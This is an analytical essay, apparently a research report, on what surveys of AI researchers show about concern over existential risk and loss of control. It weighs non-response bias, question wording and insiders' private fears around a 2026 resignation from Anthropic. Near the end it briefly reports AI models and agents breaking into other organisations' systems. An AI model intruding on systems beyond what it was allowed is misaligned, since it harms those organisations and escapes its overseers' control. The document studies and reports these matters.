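After the incidents, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 37.9% of them considered human misuse the biggest risk of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

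The 20.4% for misalignment is six times the UCL figure for existential risk, but the incidents may not account for most of that difference. Cybernews reported a few broad categories, while O'Donovan and colleagues used 51. Combining their five related categories raises the UCL figure to as much as 12%, and chance alone could move a result from 103 people by about eight points. The share of researchers who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance was no higher in October 2026 than in the fourth AI Impacts survey, although the two surveys defined the outcome differently.

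A change is easier to see in what researchers want done. In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted to pause it. The total, about 55%, compares with 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But AI Impacts asked about the general pace of AI worldwide, while Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems, and researchers alarmed by the news may have been more likely to reply to Cybernews.

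The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number, an opinion that surveys leave out when they publish only a median or a mean.

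### The results by type of question

| Question | Survey and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top worry, in the respondent's own words | O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, malicious use 10.6% |
| Three greatest concerns out of 24, to 2030 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks 26.8% |
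| Biggest risk of the next ten years | Cybernews, October 2026 | Misaligned AI 20.4%, human misuse 37.9% |
| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | AI Impacts, October 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe this century | Cybernews, October 2026 | More than 40% of respondents gave at least 10% |
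| Agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field, published 2025 | 78% |
| Wish for more AI safety research | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 72% |
| Acceptable risks and benefits before direct pursuit of AGI | AAAI, reported 2025 | 77% |

The percentages in the table measure different things. A median of 10% is the probability that a typical respondent gave, while 78% is a share of respondents, so comparing the two cannot show whether worry rose or fell.

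### One researcher in every survey

A researcher who trains AI models to read X-rays might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and want governments to pay for more safety research. But if her sister has just shared a fake video of a politician and an election is three weeks away, her biggest worry about AI may be misinformation.

She tells the UCL team about fake videos. They classify her answer as misinformation, along with 8.8% of the others, and count her among the 97% who did not mention existential risk. If she had also mentioned losing control of AI, they would have counted her answer under alignment and control as well. Either way, her 5% would not appear in the results, because the team did not ask for it.

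AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate the risk. In 2023, a researcher who answered 5% would have matched the median exactly, so a headline about the typical researcher's 5% would have described her. In the fourth round, the same answer is below the median, because 51% gave at least 10%. If she wants more safety research, she is among the 72% who do, and she is very probably among the 83% who find misinformation seriously concerning. Whether she is also among the 46% who feel that way about powerful AI with badly set goals depends on whether she thinks a 5% risk deserves "substantial" concern. Many people would say it does, but she might reserve the word for things she expects to happen.

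She would probably be among the 78% in Field's survey who agreed that researchers should be concerned, since she wants more safety research. She would probably also be in the AAAI's 77%. Cybernews gave misinformation as an example of misuse, so she would belong to the 37.9% who chose misuse, not the 20.4% who chose misalignment. She would not be among the four in ten who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, because her estimate was 5%.

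A journalist could cite her UCL answer as evidence that researchers dismiss existential risk, or her answers to Field and AI Impacts as evidence that most researchers are alarmed. Either article would misrepresent her views, which did not change between surveys.

### Marginal, or common but seldom first

O'Donovan and colleagues believe that a few powerful people have made existential risk look more important to researchers than it is. Some of their other results support this view. When they asked about AI as a whole, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. They also object that AI Impacts, by asking for probabilities, treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. A respondent who had never thought about extinction might write 5% just because the form had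 a space for a number.

However, the same reasoning about top worries would make almost every concern seem marginal. Bias received 4.5% of the answers and privacy 4.0%, but hardly anyone would conclude that 95% of AI researchers do not care about bias. With about fifty categories to choose from, the most common worry received only 10.6%.

Comparing the surveys suggests roughly how many people may care about the problem without naming it. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 46% thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey, between 3.4% and 12% of respondents mentioned existential risk or something close to it. If the two groups held similar views, between one in fourteen and one in four of those seriously concerned would raise the subject unprompted. The others would name something else, as the X-ray researcher did.

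But extinction would be a far greater harm than bias. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. A researcher who really believed the 5% estimate and weighed harms by expected deaths would put extinction first. Few researchers do, which may mean that they do not take their own estimates very seriously.

People do not usually worry in proportion to expected deaths. A man told he has a 5% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years may take his pills every morning and still worry most about the rent due on Friday. Misinformation and job losses are similarly close for many researchers, while the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey did not expect machines to surpass people at every task until the 2040s.

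Researchers who think well of AI overall can also be seriously concerned about it. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 round, 68% of participants thought AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as more robust, the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and only 20.6% were simply positive. Many of the 87% who told the UCL team that the benefits at least balanced the risks may therefore have thought the risks considerable.

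The evidence suggests that many AI researchers are concerned about existential risk but few rank it first. The best support comes from the fourth AI Impacts survey, which found both patterns among the same people. Half of the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, yet far more of them were seriously concerned about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that few researchers rank existential risk above everything else, but they did not measure concern separately, so their result is little evidence of how common it is.

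The depth of this concern is harder to judge. The 72% who want more safety research range from people who think about it every day to people who first considered it when they answered the questionnaire. Anyone who hoped to organise developers around the friendliness problem, as the LessWrong commenter did in 2012, would find many who agree that it deserves more work. But most of them would see it as one worry among several, and usually not the one they would raise themselves.

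## Whether the surveys represent the field

Half of the researchers in the fourth AI Impacts survey gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, but about nine in ten of those invited did not reply. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Whether half of the field is equally worried depends on what the researchers who did not reply think and on how far the questions shaped the answers.

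### The people who did not answer

Suppose that a share r of the people invited to a survey respond, and that a share p of those respondents are worried. The worried respondents then make up rp of everyone invited. If no non-respondent is worried, the true share is rp, and if every non-respondent is worried, it is rp plus the whole of the missing group:

rp ≤ true share ≤ rp + (1 − r)

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of those contacted responded. If half of the respondents were worried, the true share among everyone contacted could lie anywhere from 7.5% (if no nonrespondents were worried) to 92.5% (if all of them were). The range for the fourth survey is 5% to 95%. For the 78% in Field's survey, which had a response rate of about 10%, it is 8% to 98%. Fewer than 4% of those invited to the UCL survey answered its question about their greatest worry, and 3.4% of those who answered named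 existential risk, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Inviting more people at the same response rate would not narrow any of these ranges, because their width depends only on the response rate.

The limits assume nothing at all about the non-respondents, and the extremes are hard to believe. A true share of 7.5% would require every worried researcher to have replied. It is more useful to ask how much keener to reply the worried researchers would have to be. If they are k times as likely to respond as the others, then:

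true share = p ÷ (p + k(1 − p))

If half of respondents are worried, and worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share is 25%. At an overall response rate of 15%, 30% of worried researchers responded and 10% of the rest. AI Impacts used the same ratio in a reply to critics, which lowered a reported 40% to about 20%. To bring 50% down to 10%, worried researchers would have to be nine times as likely to respond, with response rates of 75% for them and 8% for the others. A response rate of 75% would be extraordinary for a survey like this. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%.

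People who take part because of the subject can differ greatly from the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of the Harvard event asked attendees an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection is probably not the only reason for the gap, since the audience was not made up of AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

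AI Impacts tried to stop people from choosing in this way. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered each respondent $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. People could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions quit without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction.

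Some researchers did refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the fourth round, AI Impacts asked those who declined for their reasons, but only 12 gave any. Two of them included worries about the consequences of such research. One did not want to help a campaign to slow AI down, and the other thought long-term risks were drawing attention away from systemic problems.

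One researcher invited to take part in an early survey, reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random, wrote to each personally and received three answers. On the whole, those three did not expect human-level machines later than the other respondents did, but three people are too few to represent the other non-respondents.

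### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Researchers can narrow the range by looking up facts about people who did not reply. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

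Such gaps distort the result only if the missing groups think differently. Academics and people in industry both gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 10%, so a survey with more of them would have found slightly more concern. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Correcting for these traits would probably barely change the overall result.

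Two older surveys found similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey whose respondents were cited less than non-respondents and were more often academics. Neither comparison could include how worried people were, the trait that matters most, because nobody can look that up for non-respondents.

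The best substitute is how much people had thought about the subject before. Someone who had thought little about it is unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey out of fear of AI. In 2023, AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents had thought about them "a great deal". The 5% median therefore did not come from people who took the survey because they were worried about AI. Such people could still have raised the share who gave at least 10%, and the comparison does not correct for the absence of sceptics like Dietterich.

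One figure that seems relevant here is unreliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports in one table that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5%. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so either one table is wrong or the two define the groups differently.

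The shortage of people from frontier laboratories is a more serious gap. AI Impacts believes the fourth survey under-represents them because their employers publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from such laboratories and from universities. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Including more laboratory staff might therefore have raised the level of concern in the survey. However, O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI, so it is hard to tell whether the survey overstates or understates concern.

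*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers probably expect powerful AI sooner, which could make them more hopeful or more afraid.

### What a change of wording does

In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question, chosen at random. It also asked everyone to imagine that machines outperformed people at every task, and to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

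| What respondents had to judge | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome, if machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability, as they had in 2022. AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, so the wording is probably the reason. People may find a catastrophe easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

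The median doubled with that change of wording, while the mean rose by only about three points. In the question about five outcomes, the median stayed at 5% but the mean fell to 9%. The mean depends heavily on the highest answers, and these were probably lower because respondents had to leave room for the other four outcomes.

The choice of figure also affects whether concern appears to have fallen, risen or stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for extinction from future AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Both medians stayed at 5%.

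The largest known effect of this kind comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study that asked college graduates, not AI researchers, about extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that the median estimate was 5% when people answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

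Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents meant a probability that small. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a person who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Her argument is reasonable, and the examples of very rare events may have lowered the graduates' answers. Even so, a probability that depends so much on how the question is asked is a poor basis for calculations such as the figure of 400 million expected deaths, which takes the researchers' 5% literally.

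### One worry, in one's own words

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided these effects by asking an open question that suggested neither a danger nor a number. An open question shows what comes to mind first and allows fair comparisons between groups. In their survey, 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. But an open question misses worries that people don't mention, such as the X-ray researcher's 5% chance of extinction.

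Sorting the answers adds some uncertainty. One respondent whose answer was sorted under malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", which clearly rejects one form of the friendliness problem. Another wrote only that AI could be misused "in the wrong hands", which might refer to cheating in exams or to war. O'Donovan and colleagues do not describe a check in which two people sorted the same answers independently. Such a check might have moved some answers between existential risk, alignment and safety, but it would not have made existential risk the most common worry.

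### Framing and funding

Dietterich told Scientific American that many of AI Impacts' questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some asked respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. But the three extinction questions did not include that assumption, and the most general one also had a median of 5%, so the assumption does not explain the result.

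Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carefully analysing the risk. He is probably right, which is a good reason not to use their answers as forecasts. It is a weaker objection to using them as a measure of opinion, since people can be worried without having analysed the risk.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. When AI Impacts named a cause, the loss of human control, respondents gave higher probabilities.

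Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she does not usually answer such emails from strangers, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond. The low response rate among highly cited researchers supports that suspicion.

The dispute over funding concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that promotes the movement, funded the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers suspect that these links influenced the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that people in AI were reconsidering whether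 effective altruists should set the field's agenda.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers believe in existential risk, and that her colleagues' views on it vary more than people think. She pointed out that she had written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it is used to pay respondents to reduce bias. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction.

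Funding is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions than the answers. AI Impacts registered its 2023 analysis in advance, published the anonymised responses and has kept most questions the same since 2016, so it had little room to adjust the results. Grace et al. later published the survey in a peer-reviewed journal. But a survey that asks thousands of people about extinction will generate headlines about it, even if few respondents would have raised the subject themselves.

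### Surveys that found little concern

Non-response is a bigger problem for the UCL survey than for the AI Impacts surveys. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it. About 5.3% of those invited finished, and the team analysed answers from 4.3%, leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. They accept that there was probably some self-selection, but they report no comparison with non-respondents. They also had a view on the subject, since they present the 3% figure as "a corrective" to the attention given to long-term risks in AI safety.

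Uneven response rates could more easily change existential risk's low ranking than the finding that few researchers named it. Suppose researchers whose greatest worry was existential risk were only a third as likely to respond as everyone else. Existential risk would then rise from sixteenth place to a close second behind malicious use, but its true share would still be just under 10%, compared with 3.4% in the survey.

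A 2016 survey was reported as showing something it had not asked about. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, asked colleagues when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the result under a headline claiming that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", although he had publicly warned of the danger. Etzioni replied that his article had offered unique data, but he did not defend the inference that researchers who thought superintelligence was far off were unconcerned about it.

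### Agreeing with an argument and respecting the work

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author argued that surveys can make the field look friendlier to safety research than it is. In Hendrycks's experience, "safety" and "value alignment" were toxic words among machine-learning researchers, who often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. A reader asked how this fit with the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which many researchers agreed that Russell's argument about alignment pointed to an important problem.

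The reply was that agreeing with an argument is different from thinking that people should work now to avert existential risk. In the next question of the same survey, more than 60% of respondents treated Russell's problem as a low concern at present. The reply also acknowledged that the claim about toxic words rested mainly on Hendrycks's own experience.

The wording of the question also lends his view some support. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument, then said whether it pointed to an important problem. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever one thinks of it. This bias could have made the argument look more popular than it was.

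AI Impacts asked the same questions again in 2023, and 54% of respondents called alignment very important or among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally did not consider it more valuable to work on today than the others. So Hendrycks was right that agreeing the problem is important does not amount to supporting work on it. The reader also had a point, because a majority of respondents would be unlikely to call alignment very important if the field regarded the whole subject as science fiction.

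### What the surveys establish

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They made up between 5% and 6% of all the researchers AI Impacts reached, so at least that share would hold this view even if every non-respondent disagreed. This disproves the claim, which Grace says she often heard, that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

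The true share is very probably much higher than this minimum. The widest gap AI Impacts measured was for people in industry, who responded at 61% of the average rate. If unconcerned researchers responded at 61% of the rate of concerned ones, a reported share of 50% would mean a true share of about 38%. With a threefold difference in response rates, the true share would be 25% or 75%, depending on which group responded more. The surveys are therefore good evidence that serious concern is common among researchers who publish, but they cannot show whether it is a majority view.

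## Whether stated concern matches private belief and conduct

Some critics suspect that AI researchers voice more fear than they feel, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. A chief executive, for example, may benefit from sounding alarmed in front of investors. Others suspect that researchers voice less fear than they feel, because they can lose the respect of colleagues by talking about extinction. This may discourage a doctoral student from sounding alarmed in front of her supervisor.

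Anonymous surveys such as AI Impacts' reduce both pressures, because an individual answer does not raise a company's share price and colleagues do not see it. Academics have less to gain from the companies' success than industry researchers do, but both groups gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment in 2023. Advertising therefore cannot explain most of the concern in the surveys, though it could still explain what people say in public.

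### Guessing what colleagues believe

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what the others believe. For example, when a lecturer asks for questions, every student may be lost, but each sees the others silent, concludes that they have understood, and stays silent too. Worried AI researchers could also mislead one another by staying silent.

To detect this, a survey has to ask people what they believe and what they think others believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that did so in May and June 2022 with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It covers answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement,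 then guessed what share of the group would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

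Researchers in the survey misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling. They thought almost half of their colleagues believed in it, but only about one in six did.

Respondents judged their peers' views on AGI much better. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents correctly expected a fairly even split. This is weaker evidence of insight than it looks because, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, people who have no idea what others think tend to guess near 50%. Such guesses would look accurate on any question that divides a field in half.

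The statement closest to the friendliness problem was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among those who took a side, 36% agreed. The share was 46% among women and 53% among respondents from under-represented minorities. Some respondents said they would have accepted a milder wording than "all-out nuclear war". Others may have agreed for reasons unrelated to an AI with goals of its own. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary of the results, reports comments that included scenarios in which a system fails in unfamiliar conditions and launches weapons.

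If researchers had been hiding this worry from one another, they would probably have guessed a figure well below 36%, and opinion would have turned out more divided than they expected. Michael and colleagues noticed that pattern on only two questions, both about whether NLP will need built-in linguistic or expert knowledge. The survey therefore gives no sign that NLP researchers underestimated how many colleagues feared a catastrophe.

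That finding dates from 2022, and the survey closed months before ChatGPT came out. More than a third of its respondents had heard of it through Twitter, where they probably saw more argument about AGI than their colleagues did. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published a conference version, but it reports the same survey. It would take newer answers to both kinds of question to show whether researchers misjudge one another today.

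### Why the subject was awkward at work

People may avoid a subject because they know it divides their colleagues. In the same year as the NLP survey, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why good conversations about AGI were spreading so slowly among machine-learning researchers, and the attitudes he listed included "that's not my job".

A researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory replied to him that raising AGI safety there was a faux pas, even over lunch. The researcher said it distracted people from their work and was rude, because it implied that work they all cared about might be harmful. It also marked the speaker as a member of an unpopular online subculture. On this account, engineers take up an ethical problem when the people around them reward them for it, as they did with fairness, so better arguments would not have helped much.

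That group was not trying to build AGI, and companies that were might have been more open. But Michael Page, who had worked at OpenAI, confirmed that existential risk had not been a common topic there, which surprised one outsider.

These are individual recollections, but they fit Hendrycks's experience that "safety" was a toxic word in the field. They also help reconcile researchers' silence with the survey results. A researcher could have kept quiet just because she expected an awkward conversation, even if she thought her colleagues were worried too.

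### Coxon's resignation

The claim that insiders hide their fear became front-page news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. This is capabilities research, so his career did not depend on the danger he warned about.

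Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

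In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports the researcher's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but were racing to build the technology first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. So by his own account, his opening claim about "the people building AI" cannot apply to all of them. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains, but he did not call it fake.

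Two people still at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

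Hubinger's figure looks close to the 10% median in the fourth AI Impacts survey, but it reflects much more worry because he meant the death of everyone within ten years. The AI Impacts question had no deadline and included disempowerment, which people might survive.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, and others joined in. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a meaningful risk and warned of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thought 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

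The evidence for the claim about private fear is mixed. Coxon named no executive and quoted no conversation. The best independent support is from Axios, whose reporters had talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the fear exists, but their openness suggests that by September 2026 an Anthropic employee could voice it without much risk to his standing. Both men also work on safety, so the colleagues they know best are probably more worried than most.

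### What the sceptics answered

Several journalists objected that Coxon had offered no evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, although she credited him with giving up his shares. Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News, pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company's practices. This is a good objection to the charge that the companies act irresponsibly, which documents could help to prove, but a weaker one to the claim about what his colleagues believe, since two of them confirmed it almost at once.

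Other critics accepted that the fear was sincere but thought it mistaken. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He doubts that AI systems will improve themselves explosively, because they remain weak at intuition and creativity and because people and organisations slow the work down. But he believes that Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of laboratory employees, perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views.

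Lambert also suggests how such a group could exaggerate. He and his friends outside the companies agree that people inside them, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and he thinks living in such surroundings distorts anyone's judgement. If he is right, pluralistic ignorance could work in the opposite direction to the one Coxon described. In an office where fear is normal, employees who privately put the risk at 1% might keep quiet, and everyone would overestimate how worried their colleagues were. This is only a possibility, but the public statements of worried employees cannot rule it out.

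The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that the companies are acting on an ideology in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. He thinks the real hazard is narrower and comes from agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and days to run unsupervised, and that the companies could simply stop building them. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human being. Emil Michael, the US Department of Defense's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

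These people dispute the belief about AI, not Coxon's report that his colleagues hold it, so they could all be right and his report could still be accurate.

### The charge that alarm is marketing

Some critics deny that Anthropic and OpenAI are sincere. They say the two companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour companies already in the lead. The timing gives these critics some support, since Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

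*Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* excerpts an essay which says that gloomy reports and interviews may also be meant to attract engineers from a culture already full of such fears. The essay argues that a company that believed its own warnings would have a moral duty to lobby with all its resources until its rivals changed course, and that a company that does less is perhaps not really concerned.

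But the worry predates OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky was already raising it in 2001. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a "corporate PR stunt" was demonstrably false because the concerns go back decades. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the proceedings published on openparliament.ca.

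Raising the alarm can also hurt a company financially, which makes it a risky form of advertising. After Coxon's post, David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, demanded a pause in Anthropic's share offering until someone could investigate the claims. Newport, a critic of the companies, argues that they could abandon their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, which would mean that they are not acting for purely commercial reasons.

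Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he accused. But if he had wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic, he would have stayed until November, when his equity there would have started to vest.

Commercial motives probably influence when executives speak and which dangers they emphasise. But they do not explain well why a researcher would give a warning that costs him his shares, or why academics express similar worries when they answer anonymously.

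### Racing and fearing the race

The dilemma about lobbying assumes that people's conduct reveals what they believe. Marks said instead that frightened people carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would win. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

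In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two companies each rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. Both rate a joint slowdown 3 and a joint race 1. Each rates racing alone 4 and slowing down alone 0. Racing is one point better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. An observer who saw only the race could not tell that both companies would have preferred a joint slowdown.

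This defence has a limit, because extinction would kill the winner too. A company that thought its own racing added greatly to the danger would not rank racing alone as the best outcome. To keep racing, it has to believe that its restraint would barely reduce the risk, or that it would reach the goal more safely than its rivals. Such beliefs are convenient and would excuse almost any conduct. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pressing ahead.

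In 2026 the companies sometimes acted as frightened people would, but not consistently. Both paused some work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Lambert notes that OpenAI sometimes took weeks to learn of its agents' hacks. He blames overwork and frantic competition, which can make a company careless even when its staff are worried.

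### Papers, staff and spending

Another measure of conduct is the share of the field's papers, laboratory staff and money that goes to safety. A low share does not necessarily mean that few researchers are concerned. If half of all AI researchers were seriously concerned and each spent 4% of their working time on safety, it would still make up only 2% of the field's work.

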